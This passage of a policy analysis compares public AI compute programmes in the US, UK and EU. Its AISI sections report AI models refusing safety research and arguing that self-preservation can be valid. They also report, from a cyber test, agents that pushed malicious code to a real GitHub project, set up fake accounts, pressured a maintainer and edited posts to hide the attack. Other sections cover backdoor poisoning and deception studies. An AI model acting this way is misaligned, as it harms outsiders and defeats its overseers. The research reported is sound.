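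The best estimate of the pilot's capacity is from 2024 and is now out of date. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, added up the six government systems in the pilot as of that April and got 3.77 exaFLOPS, or nearly four billion billion calculations a second. That matches Nagar and Eaves's figure of roughly 5,000 H100 chips. Summit, which was due to close in October 2024, supplied 87.5 percent of this capacity. The other five systems together came to roughly 600 H100s.

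AI projects also had these machines for only part of the time. CSET estimated that they were allocated 3.2 yottaFLOPs of computing (3.2 × 10²⁴ calculations), about ten days of work for all six systems at full capacity. If a single project had received everything, it could probably have trained GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. A risk review aimed at large training runs would have had very little to review, so leaving it out probably did no harm in 2024. This argument gets weaker as training becomes cheaper, and it never applied to small specialised models.

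### Hidden attacks and model internals

The anniversary article describes two projects that bear directly on safety. One is MalInstructCoder, from the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, which tests AI coding assistants for hidden attacks. These assistants learn to follow requests through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good answers. Someone who can tamper with a model's training may be able to teach it a hidden habit, such as adding malicious code to the working functions that programmers request.

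The Louisiana team built MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could manipulate coding assistants in this way while their output still looked normal. NSF reports that the team found a new kind of risk, in which the attacker targets the assistant instead of the software it writes. A user who checks only whether the program runs would not notice the attack. NSF's short account doesn't name the models tested or say how often the attack succeeded, so it is evidence that the danger is real but not of its size. Still, a safety priority is meant to produce this kind of work, in which university researchers use public computing to look for a flaw that companies selling coding assistants have little reason to publicize.

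The National Deep Inference Fabric, at Northeastern University in Boston, is a research facility for studying what goes on inside large models. A language model turns its input into an answer through many layers of calculation. Researchers can record the numbers passed between layers, change some of them and see how the answer changes, which helps them work out what a given part of the model does. Few academics have the chips to do this on a large model, so the Fabric uses NAIRR resources and DeltaAI, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, to give researchers across the country this kind of access.

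Antypas says the goal is to let scientists "probe and alter internals of trillion-parameter AI models". Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 have already passed that size. The Fabric is also the closest thing in the programme to the platform GovAI proposed, although researchers can only use it to study the internals of models whose weights are available, which excludes most of the leading American ones. NSF describes what researchers will be able to do with the Fabric but has not reported any findings, so for now it is better evidence of support for alignment research than of results.

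The anniversary article also features KnotGym, a simulated environment from Cornell University in which AI models try to tie and untie knots. The models did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex. KnotGym is an independent evaluation, but it measures spatial reasoning, not how dangerous a model is.

Two of the five projects in the article concern security or interpretability. So, arguably, do two of the four in Antypas's slides, one on removing backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off) and one on whether compressed language models remain accurate and robust. NSF chose these projects to show the programme at its best, so the proportions are weak evidence about the other 800.

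### Relying on gifts

By April 2025 the pilot had 26 donors from outside government, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as smaller companies and non-profits. By Davies and Vipra's figures, private contributions made up nearly three-quarters of the pilot's total value. NSF's list doesn't give the value of any individual contribution, so the hyperscalers' share is unclear.

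Voltage Park, a company that rents out AI chips, joined the pilot later and promised one million H100-hours. At $2.50 an hour, that is worth $2.5 million, and Isambard-AI would deliver as much computing in about a week. The gift is small for the industry, but by CSET's figures the pilot allocated only about 1.2 million H100-hours in total in its first months.

The obvious risk is that a donor stops giving. Under the pilot's terms, resources may disappear from the list once projects have used up a contribution. Government contributions can also run out. Summit was due to shut down at the end of 2023, but the Department of Energy kept it running for some months without extra funding so that the pilot could use it. When the chair of the House Science Committee asked what would replace it, Oak Ridge's Georgia Tourassi called that "a very good question" and said the department might help again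 if there was enough interest.

Donors could also influence the research, though the evidence is mixed. Only federal agencies that contribute resources sit on the steering committee, and a separate working group handles allocations. But in its 2025 notice, NSF describes the donors' technical representatives as "directly involved in the allocation and utilization" of what their companies give. This makes no difference to a team that uses a government machine to test an open-weight model. When a team tests a closed model with credits donated by its developer, the company under test helps decide who gets those credits, so the evaluation falls short of independent even if the company behaves well. The call instructions place duties on users but none on donors, who do not have to promise, for example, to keep serving a researcher whose results embarrass them.

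Since August 2025 the pilot has also had a "Deep Partnership" track, which OpenMined's *Two Years In* describes as sustained, hands-on collaboration between donors and research teams. OpenMined is itself a non-profit donor that builds tools for research on private data. This kind of collaboration is probably what a team working with a hospital dataset needs, but it would be the wrong arrangement for a safety test of the donor's own product.

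NSF calls the partnership model "VERY advantageous" because it offers a much richer mix of resources than government could provide alone. NSF is assessing its own programme, but its view is hard to dispute given the money available. Without donors, the pilot would have had no access to closed models and far fewer modern chips.

### A permanent centre, without the computers

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, and NSF is now turning it into a lasting programme. In September 2026 it awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award funds a single national portal, user support, training, a user forum, and coordination of donors and government machines.

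NSF ruled out using the centre's award to buy or run the hardware that researchers use, to carry out research, or to hold competitions for new resources. The annual budget is $7 million, about an eighth of the Task Force's lower figure for an operator. NSF will review the centre after two years, and further funding depends on its performance, NSF's priorities and the money available, so a later government could shrink it without changing any law.

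Hardware has to come from elsewhere. NSF is spending about $457 million on a Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, which should begin operating in fiscal year 2027. In August 2026, NSF also announced $100 million for state and regional AI hubs. Together these amount to about a quarter of the $2.25 billion that the Task Force wanted for resources, and the Texas facility will serve every field of science.

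Congress still hasn't authorised the full resource. The centre's money comes from NSF's normal budget, the agency told FedScoop (*NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*). The CREATE AI Act, which would put NAIRR into law, cleared committees in both chambers in 2024 but went no further, as Axios (2024) reported. Its sponsors reintroduced it, and the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor, argued that without it, advanced AI research might happen only behind closed doors at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In early September, LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) still listed the committee vote as the bill's latest action, and there has been no sign of a floor vote since.

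Even if the bill passed, it would guarantee little. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), the text the committee took up, sets no budget and directs NSF to seek in-kind gifts. NSF would have to establish the resource only if its director judged the pilot a success. The bill requires AI safety training for new users and a safety and ethics review of the resources offered, such as datasets and models, but it does not require a risk review of projects or reserve a share for safety research.

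The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that was formerly the US AI Safety Institute, was an obvious candidate for such a share. On the same day, the committee voted to put the centre into law with $20 million a year, an amount Obernolte called insufficient. Federal agencies can already apply to NAIRR, so the centre could request computing time, but it would have to compete with all other applicants.

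## The UK's AI Research Resource and its reserved share for safety evaluation

The British government has promised its AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, a guaranteed share of the country's public AI compute. The House committee left a reservation like this out of its bill. AISI decides what to run on its share and doesn't have to compete with other applicants for it. The arrangement has already led to useful experiments on how training makes models unsafe. It helps much less with testing the leading commercial models, because AISI needs their developers' permission.

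### Two machines and a plan for twenty times more

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) started with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. Government Technology's *Compute roadmap to boost AI* lists Nvidia, HPE, Dell and Intel as the industry partners. UKRI, the main public funder of British research, now offers general users time on Isambard-AI or Zenith, apparently Dawn's successor.

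Isambard-AI started with 168 chips. Almost 60 projects used about 100,000 GPU-hours on them between January and early June 2025, according to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used* (2025). The full machine started up in July 2025. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026) reports that a year later it had served around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, and that every call for computing time had drawn more requests than the machine could meet. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the centre that runs it, said demand had been "pent up".

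The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises over £1 billion to raise AIRR's capacity from 21 AI exaFLOPS to 420 by 2030. AI exaFLOPS measure low-precision arithmetic, which is adequate for AI work but gives higher figures than the usual measure for scientific supercomputers. The planned capacity equals roughly 110,000 of Isambard-AI's chips, or about one frontier cluster of 2026. The leading developers will presumably have moved well beyond that by 2030. But even a tenth of the planned capacity would equal two Isambard-AIs, which is a lot for a government evaluator.

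Annual spending should pass £300 million in 2029. The government wants a mix of its own supercomputers and rented cloud capacity, and it may let private partners design, build and run some of the machines. The roadmap's buying principles include supplier diversity, security and the ability to move work between systems, but they don't cover AISI testing a company's model on chips rented from that company. This didn't matter much while AIRR consisted of university machines, but it will once AIRR rents from a hyperscaler that also develops AI.

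### Two guaranteed tracks of unknown size

AIRR's general-use track offers short allocations to academics, public bodies and companies. A second track is for longer scientific projects in fields the government has chosen, such as nuclear fusion and engineering biology. AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI start-ups, each have their own track. The government guarantees them capacity, which they allocate themselves.

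The roadmap justifies AISI's track on the grounds that AISI needs to "operate independently, flexibly, and at scale". It lists the expected uses as evaluating models, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and analysing risks from the most advanced AI.

The roadmap doesn't give the size of either track, and no figure seems to have appeared since. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, said when the plan came out that "more detail is needed". Without a number, nobody outside government can tell whether AISI has 1% or 20% of Isambard-AI, whether it uses its share, or whether a minister has quietly cut it. The guarantee is also only a policy. Keir Starmer's government published it, and Andy Burnham, who has since become prime minister, could change it without going to Parliament.

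Safety has a firmer place in the grant that paid for Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an excerpt from the grant terms, lists "AI safety research" as the machine's first purpose, ahead of general computing for universities and non-profits. It also names the Frontier Model Taskforce, which later became AISI, as one of the public bodies the machine should serve. Because the government set the safety purpose before it paid out the grant, it didn't need to pass a new law or negotiate with existing users.

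### What AISI's computing has produced

The University of Bristol picked ten projects to mark Isambard-AI's first year. Two of them concern AI safety, and AISI was involved in both.

In the first, AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Developers train models on text scraped from the open web, so anyone who publishes online can try to plant harmful text in the training data. The team wanted to know how much malicious text it takes to install a backdoor during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of text. Most people had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain share of the data. If so, an attacker would need a hundred times as many poisoned documents for a model trained on a hundred times as much text, and the largest models would be fairly safe because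 of their size.

The experiments found instead that model size barely mattered. An attacker could plant a working backdoor in small and large models alike with about 250 poisoned documents. Producing that many documents is easy, but getting them past the filters that developers apply to their data may be harder, and the backdoor might not survive the further training that companies do before release. Still, the finding removes a reason for complacency about large models. Anthropic's involvement might raise doubts about the study's independence, though the result is as unwelcome for Anthropic as for its competitors.

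The other project came from Geodesic, a non-profit founded in July 2025. Geodesic reported receiving about $500,000 worth of H100 hours from AISI, in addition to a $124,660 grant that two of its researchers had won before it was founded. At $2.50 an hour, the H100 time comes to around 200,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.5% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity.

Geodesic tested whether language models learn to behave like the AIs described in their training data. Pre-training text contains many stories in which an AI lies to people or seizes power, and a model that has learned it is an AI might imitate those characters. The team trained open-source language models from scratch, which gave it control over all their training data. It added artificial news reports, research articles and fiction to the pre-training data, some with dangerous AIs and some with trustworthy ones.

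Bad role models led to more deception and power-seeking, and good ones had the opposite effect. The good examples worked strongly even when they made up only 0.1 percent of the data, but the university's short account doesn't give rates of misbehavior before and after, so it is hard to judge how large the effect was. The university also reports that OpenAI has since used Geodesic's artificial texts in its own experiments, and Geodesic Research says that frontier developers are now using its methods. If so, a small grant of public computing has influenced companies that the government has no power to direct.

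Geodesic acknowledged the main weakness of its work, that the results may not hold for larger models or in more realistic tests. After pre-training, developers now put models through long rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Geodesic worries that this stage may be the most important source of misalignment, and thinks that good behaviour learned in pre-training has to be robust enough to survive it.

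Both projects were well suited to a public supercomputer because the researchers had to control the training data. Access to a finished commercial model wouldn't have allowed that, and an ordinary academic group with four GPUs couldn't have done the work.

It is unclear how much other work AISI's share has produced. AISI has published a good deal of research on open-weight models, which it could run on a public machine. For example, it found that two leading open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. AISI lists these studies on its blog but doesn't say there which computers it used. A yearly statement of the GPU-hours AISI received, used and passed on to others would make the share much easier to assess.

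### Alignment grants with Amazon's computers

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside alignment researchers that the government launched in July 2025. It offers grants of up to £1 million and, according to the UK government, up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic is also supplying compute and that the project includes venture capital for companies working on alignment. By February 2026 the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million and AISI had chosen its first 60 projects, an average of at most £450,000 each.

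The government gives alignment researchers Amazon credits, which is a little odd given that it has its own AI supercomputer. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, £5 million in credits buys about 2.7 million hours, which Isambard-AI could deliver in three weeks. The government probably uses credits because the Alignment Project is international, while calls for time on AIRR are open to people based in Britain. But this means that the country's largest public programme for alignment research relies on suppliers for compute, much as the American NAIRR pilot does.

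AISI lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the project's backers, along with governments and charitable funders. Zico Kolter sits on both the project's advisory board and OpenAI's board. These ties would be a clear conflict of interest if the project were testing an OpenAI model. They matter less for alignment research, because a method that makes models follow their developers' intentions is useful whoever paid for it, but the companies could still nudge the project towards methods that suit them.

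The project may also be a one-off. AISI says on its page for applicants, *The Alignment Project*, that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Testing closed models by permission

Owning chips doesn't help evaluators test a model whose weights are held elsewhere. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published in spring 2026, shows how much evaluators depend on the developer. The study tested whether three Anthropic models, one of them before its release, and OpenAI's GPT-5 would sabotage safety research.

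The researchers had each model act as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, with tasks such as preparing training data or choosing a system to monitor another model. In some scenarios the work would change the model itself, for instance by making it less inclined to preserve itself. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated the users and the software, and a grader checked for deliberately bad work. The grader flagged a few cases, but the researchers read a sample of them and found only false alarms.

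There was no clear sabotage, but two of the Anthropic models often refused to help with safety research, sometimes arguing that self-preservation can be valid. Sonnet 4.5 also said it might be in a test in about 27 to 36 percent of cases, and the unreleased Opus 4.5 did so in 13 to 17 percent, depending on whether the model reasoned before acting. Models that suspect a test may behave better than usual, so the lack of clear sabotage is less reassuring.

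The figure for GPT-5 was zero, but this means little because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had not let AISI read its models' full reasoning, so AISI had far fewer places to look for such remarks. How much the test could find depended on the developer's decision about access, and AISI's own computing made no difference.

Foreign governments, as well as developers, can disrupt AISI's access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It took 17 days to restore access. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain. It was, but the episode also showed that a foreign government can interrupt Britain's main safety tests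 with a request.

AISI has no statutory powers over access to models, which a House of Commons committee listed in November among ten gaps in the UK's framework. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI isn't a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

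The government disagrees about the remedy. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC in December that unilateral British rules could cost the country access to technology developed abroad, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that a British law could have only a limited effect when frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China. Burnham prefers an international agreement, which he wants the G20 group of large economies to reach in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Its core principle is that humans always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

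Reynolds has a point about leverage, since a developer could respond to a testing law by releasing its models in Britain later or not at all. But without a law, AISI's access depends on the goodwill of companies and the White House, which September showed to be unreliable. The government could instead ask for test access as a supplier term in the cloud contracts it plans to sign for AIRR, because the largest cloud companies also develop or sell advanced models. Microsoft and Google DeepMind already have voluntary partnerships with AISI. Such a term wouldn't cover developers that don't bid.

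### The cyber test of July 2026

An important AISI finding of 2026 came from a test that went wrong. AISI had given AI agents a hacking challenge on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, to compare a new range with an older one. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and the developers' filters against hacking were off so that AISI could measure the models' full capabilities.

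On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

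AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The worst run combined several kinds of attack. The agent researched the project's maintainers, set up fake accounts and used them to press a maintainer to accept its code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent people files and messages to try to get them or their AI coding assistants to run malicious code. AISI also found that one agent had left instructions on GitHub that later agents used. The maintainer refused the code and AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

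AISI's design choices contributed to the agents' behaviour. Some runs had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible by the intended route, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for weaker models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. But some agents attacked even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the attacks.

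The model might be excused if it took the maintainer for a character in the exercise. A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested this. When an agent works for a long time, software condenses its earlier work into a summary, and the agent continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model carry on in a simulation with no internet access, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

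With about four additions to the summary, most of Mythos 5's answers described the attack as harmful and outside the task, but even with sixteen it attacked every time. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 attempts. In its written reasoning, it often dismissed the maintainer as simulated on weak evidence, such as a project file that any human programmer using an AI assistant might have.

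Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked after describing the attack as harmful when asked. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model whose reasoning mentioned more often that it might be in an alignment test, which may partly explain its good behaviour. The gap between answers and actions also varied with the wording of the question. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against trusting what a model says about its own conduct, but weaker evidence about how often any given model would attack in ordinary use.

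This is a remarkable result for a public evaluator to publish because it is bad for Anthropic and embarrassing for AISI itself. It is also useful to anyone who deploys agents. AISI decided independently what to publish, but what it could examine depended on cooperation with Anthropic. The two organisations shared their findings, and the researchers could read each model's full reasoning, which the public never sees.

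The roadmap leaves AISI to manage its reserved capacity, so nobody outside the institute has to approve a risky experiment beforehand. The people at greatest risk in the July incident were GitHub users who didn't know about the test. AISI has since promised tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an agent while it runs, and checks that tasks are solvable. It has also asked METR, an independent American evaluator, to review the incident. A permanent outside check on AISI's most dangerous tests would be better than a review after each accident. AISI doesn't mention Isambard-AI in its account, but it would need the same precautions if it tested open-weight agents there.

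### From "Safety" to "Security"

AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, argues that the institute's mandate narrowed from broad safety to national security and that the rebranding put civil society's concerns out of scope, so people affected by AI systems lost a way to contest them. The study still rates the institute's accountability as adequate, because it publishes its evaluations and releases its testing software for free.

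The government's documents suggest more continuity. When the government founded the institute, it wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that "both AI safety and security are in scope". Five months after the renaming, the roadmap still described AISI's work as "AI safety and security".

AISI's published work mostly supports the government. Since its renaming in February 2025, the institute has launched the Alignment Project, tested models for sabotage and studied how to control untrustworthy ones. It has also worked on subjects that are hard to call national security, such as models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. No post since the renaming has a title about discrimination, which fits the critics' complaint, but no earlier post did either. The renaming seems to have changed little about the institute's work on alignment and dangerous capabilities.

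Reserving compute for a named body avoids having to decide which projects count as safety research, but the body's remit then determines what the share is for. A minister could narrow the uses of the safety share by narrowing AISI's remit further, even if the number of reserved GPU-hours stayed the same.

Some of AISI's supporters want it to move in another direction. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that it support a British industry of AI testing firms, for which AISI would need a wider mandate. They also warn it against spreading its staff too thinly, for example by becoming a research funder. That warning is reasonable, but giving computing time to outside groups takes few staff, and Geodesic's experiment suggests that it can achieve a lot for the resources used.

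### What everyone else signs up to

The University of Bristol's published grant terms require Isambard-AI's other users to make every reasonable effort to share useful results with the public, and bar them from doing research for private or commercial gain. Whoever creates intellectual property keeps it. A clause on ethical approval covers installing and running the machine, not the research that users do on it. The terms do not require a risk review for large requests or a test of a finished model.

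The application routes mostly add priorities rather than obligations. UKRI's general route gives 10,000 GPU-hours, which users must use within three months. A larger open call offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours over six or twelve months. Startup Networks' *AIRR compute opportunity* lists that call's priority fields as materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technologies, and AI-driven research and scientific discovery. The Sovereign AI Unit has also run a call for university researchers. According to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, independent AI researchers judged proposals on their ambition, their fit with four fields (including defence and national security) and the applicants' record with GPUs.

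AI safety isn't a priority field in either of the larger calls. Alignment researchers can still apply, but a group that wants to train models from scratch without AISI's backing is in a weak position. The general route's 10,000 hours would cover a full run of the HELM tests on one model, but Geodesic received 20 times as much. AISI therefore strongly influences which large safety projects run on the public machine, including projects that might criticise its methods.

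Start-ups have a more generous route through the Sovereign AI Fund, which is worth up to £500 million and invests in British AI companies. Each company it backs can get up to a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. At $2.50 an hour, that is a subsidy of up to $2.5 million. The UK government first named six companies and said it was talking to around 30 more. One of the six, Prima Mente, spent its million hours on a 100-billion-parameter model that should distinguish kinds of Alzheimer's disease using a blood sample.

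The clearest return obligation in the British programme is that the state can take shares in companies through the fund. This doesn't always apply to support given as compute. Sovereign AI describes compute as a "non-equity" form of help and treats companies that receive only compute separately from those it has invested in.

Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* requires companies to do substantial AI research in Britain. Sovereign AI also considers their strategic relevance, growth prospects, research quality and ambition, and genuine need for computing. Companies undergo due diligence and must obey the law, including copyright law. "Trust and assurance" is one of the fund's focus areas, and the government is also seeking ways to manage the risks of AI agents through a separate £180 million purchasing scheme. The government is therefore willing to pay companies to make AI safer, but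 no published term on any of these routes seems to oblige a recipient to test its own model for dangerous abilities or to let AISI do so.

The fund is also hard to reconcile with the original grant, which banned commercial use of Isambard-AI in 2023. Within three years, companies were training products on the machine. Either start-ups use it under separate terms or the government has relaxed the old ones, and neither the fund nor the university explains which. A safety condition in the same kind of document could lose its effect just as easily if nobody were responsible for enforcing it.

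Sovereign AI reported in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) that it received over 200 applications from start-ups in its first three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours. That is 1.4 times what all of Isambard-AI can deliver in a year. Sovereign AI responded by doubling the start-ups' share, again without publishing its size.

The queue is long enough that the government could ask for a safety test and still allocate every hour of compute. Not every model would need one. Testing a model that reads blood samples for signs of dementia would be a poor use of AISI's staff, but a general-purpose agent or a model that designs proteins might deserve a few days of their time. The test would be a modest addition to the due diligence that the few dozen companies involved already go through. It would also give AISI a right to see the models, which it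 doesn't have with Anthropic or OpenAI.

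## The EU's AI Factories and Gigafactories

Britain's AISI has reserved computing but no legal right to test developers' models. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, demand access to general-purpose AI models and test them, and the Commission can fine developers that refuse. But no published rule seems to reserve public computing for that work, although the EU is spending heavily on computing for start-ups and researchers.

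The money goes to two programmes. AI Factories are supercomputing centres that give start-ups and researchers free machine time and help using it. Gigafactories, none of which exists yet, will be much larger private data centres, and public authorities promise to buy time on them.

### Who pays and who decides

Both programmes belong to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and more than thirty European and neighbouring states buy supercomputers together. In January 2026 the EU's governments amended EuroHPC's founding regulation to add Gigafactories. The text they had agreed on beforehand, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), lets the EU contribute up to €4.12 billion to EuroHPC if the participating states contribute at least as much.

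The Commission and the EU's member states each hold half the votes on EuroHPC's governing board for most Gigafactory decisions. A decision needs the support of the Commission and of at least 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the population of all member states, so the Commission can block a rule but can't impose one alone. Three industry associations are also members of EuroHPC, and their influence comes mainly from appointing some members of its advisory groups.

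For AI Factories, the EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running the supercomputer, according to the Council of the EU's *Boosting AI with supercomputers*. The host country and its partners pay the rest, and computing time is split in the same proportion. EuroHPC allocates the EU's share through Europe-wide calls, and the national share is allocated under national rules.

### Free computing within days

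EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 19 factories and 13 antennas, which are smaller centres that connect users in countries such as Belgium, Ireland and the UK to a factory elsewhere. Interface, a Berlin think tank, reported in October 2025 that the Commission had added six sites to the thirteen EuroHPC had already chosen. Slides by Axner (2026) show that at least ten of the 19 factories were still waiting for their new systems in January 2026. The network's most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100 chips.

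*Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation for users of a Czech supercomputing centre, describes three tracks on which companies can apply.

| Track | GPU-hours | Length | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | 50,000 to 2.4 million | 3 to 12 months | 2 weeks after a cut-off date |

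The Large Scale track has two cut-off dates a month, so even the biggest request should get an answer within about a month. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the largest allocation is worth $6 million, more than twice the most that Britain's Sovereign AI Fund gives a start-up. A separate track serves academics, public authorities and joint EU projects.

In return, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, users generally commit only to acknowledging the computing resources in their publications, contributing to events that publicise the results, and submitting a final report. Applicants must also be established in an eligible country. For the oldest machines, the list extends beyond the EU to Britain, Israel, Turkey, Ukraine and Tunisia, but not to the United States.

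EuroHPC describes the factories as places to develop "trustworthy" generative AI models, but that word doesn't appear among the users' general commitments, though individual calls can add terms. For the two small tracks, *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* gives technical feasibility as the basis for a decision, and two working days seems too short to judge a model's trustworthiness. Experts assess Large Scale and science applications against further criteria, so EuroHPC could add a safety check there.

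EuroHPC therefore already has the tiers and reviewers for the kind of risk review that Heim and Anderljung proposed for the American resource, but it does not ask about harm.

That gap probably does little damage at present. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. An allocation of 2.4 million GPU-hours on H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed provides about 3.5 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a third of the threshold. So a company would need several of the largest allocations to train such a model from scratch. Small specialised models are the exception, as in the American pilot.

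### What start-ups want and what stops them

The best evidence on demand comes from Poland, which has two of the 19 factories. Interface's *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026) draws on interviews with five start-ups, one factory operator and four organisations that support the local industry. Three of the start-ups work in health care and two in space and defence. The sample is small, and neither Polish factory was operating yet, so the interviewees could only describe what they expected.

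All five start-ups named the cost of computing as an important constraint. Half of the ten interviewees worried about paperwork, and one founder wanted a decision within two to four weeks. EuroHPC's official timetable meets that, but its times are targets and don't cover how long an approved user waits for a slot on a busy machine.

Six of the ten interviewees raised concerns about intellectual property. One start-up attributed up to 95 percent of its value to the data it had collected and labelled, and had bought its own machines partly to protect that data. Three interviewees wanted their work isolated from other users' work well enough to pass an outside security audit. Four wanted to move easily between a factory and a commercial cloud, since a start-up whose product succeeds will usually have to leave the factory.

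The start-ups' interest in sovereignty was more practical than the EU's speeches suggest. They cared about where their data is stored and who owns the results, and Interface concluded that most would probably accept an American cloud company that guaranteed both by contract. Gaia-X had a similar experience when its ownership criterion attracted few customers.

A company that guards its training data this closely would resist handing it to a government safety tester, but testing the finished model through an API wouldn't require the data. Hardly any of these companies would need such a test anyway, because none of the five builds a large general-purpose model, and Interface describes their systems as narrow and specialised.

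The most serious obstacle is EU state-aid law, which limits selective subsidies to companies. An exemption covers EuroHPC's half of each machine, but the national half depends on each country's own arrangements, and Poland hadn't settled its own by mid-2026. Marek Kasztelnik, who coordinates the factory in Kraków, thinks other countries face the same issue. Until a country resolves it, start-ups may be unable to use up to half of its factory's computing on the free terms EuroHPC advertises.

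Interface found no evidence on whether demand will exceed capacity. EuroHPC's website has a section for awarded projects, but a list of awards doesn't show how many GPU-hours went unused or how many applicants were turned down. Without this information, it is hard to judge whether stricter terms would drive users away.

In a May 2024 report, before the AI Factories existed, the European Court of Auditors criticised a similar weakness in the EU's AI policy. The Commission had increased spending on AI research but couldn't adequately track what the money achieved. The EU's investment targets dated from 2018, and shared facilities for testing AI had been slow to start. The auditors recommended performance targets and better monitoring.

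The Council adopted the AI Factory rules a month later, so the audit doesn't show whether they work. The Gigafactory rules at least address the complaint. Under the Council's 2025 text, each host must send EuroHPC's board an audit report and data on the use of the EU's computing time every January. The board must also monitor how that time is divided among types of user and correct any serious imbalance. The hosts report to the board, though, so a researcher who wants to know how much time went to safety work would still depend on EuroHPC publishing the data.

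### Gigafactories and the promise to buy

The plan for Gigafactories has changed several times. Early versions had four or five sites, and some reports suggested that the money would cover only two. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) now provide for seven, in two sizes. Participating states must at least match the EU's funding. The figures below are per site.

| | Medium (four sites) | Large (three sites) |
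|---|---|---|
| Chips in the first phase (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Power for computing after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |

A large site would match the frontier cluster that Woodward and Rogoyski describe. EuroHPC expects each large site to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, nearly all of it private money.

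The amended regulation allowed the public side either to pay for part of the hardware or to commit to buying time on it, and EuroHPC chose the second option. A consortium finances and builds the site, passes a technical audit, and then receives regular payments for five years in exchange for computing services. Unlike the French state in Cloudwatt, the public side is a customer, not an owner, so it pays only if the machine works.

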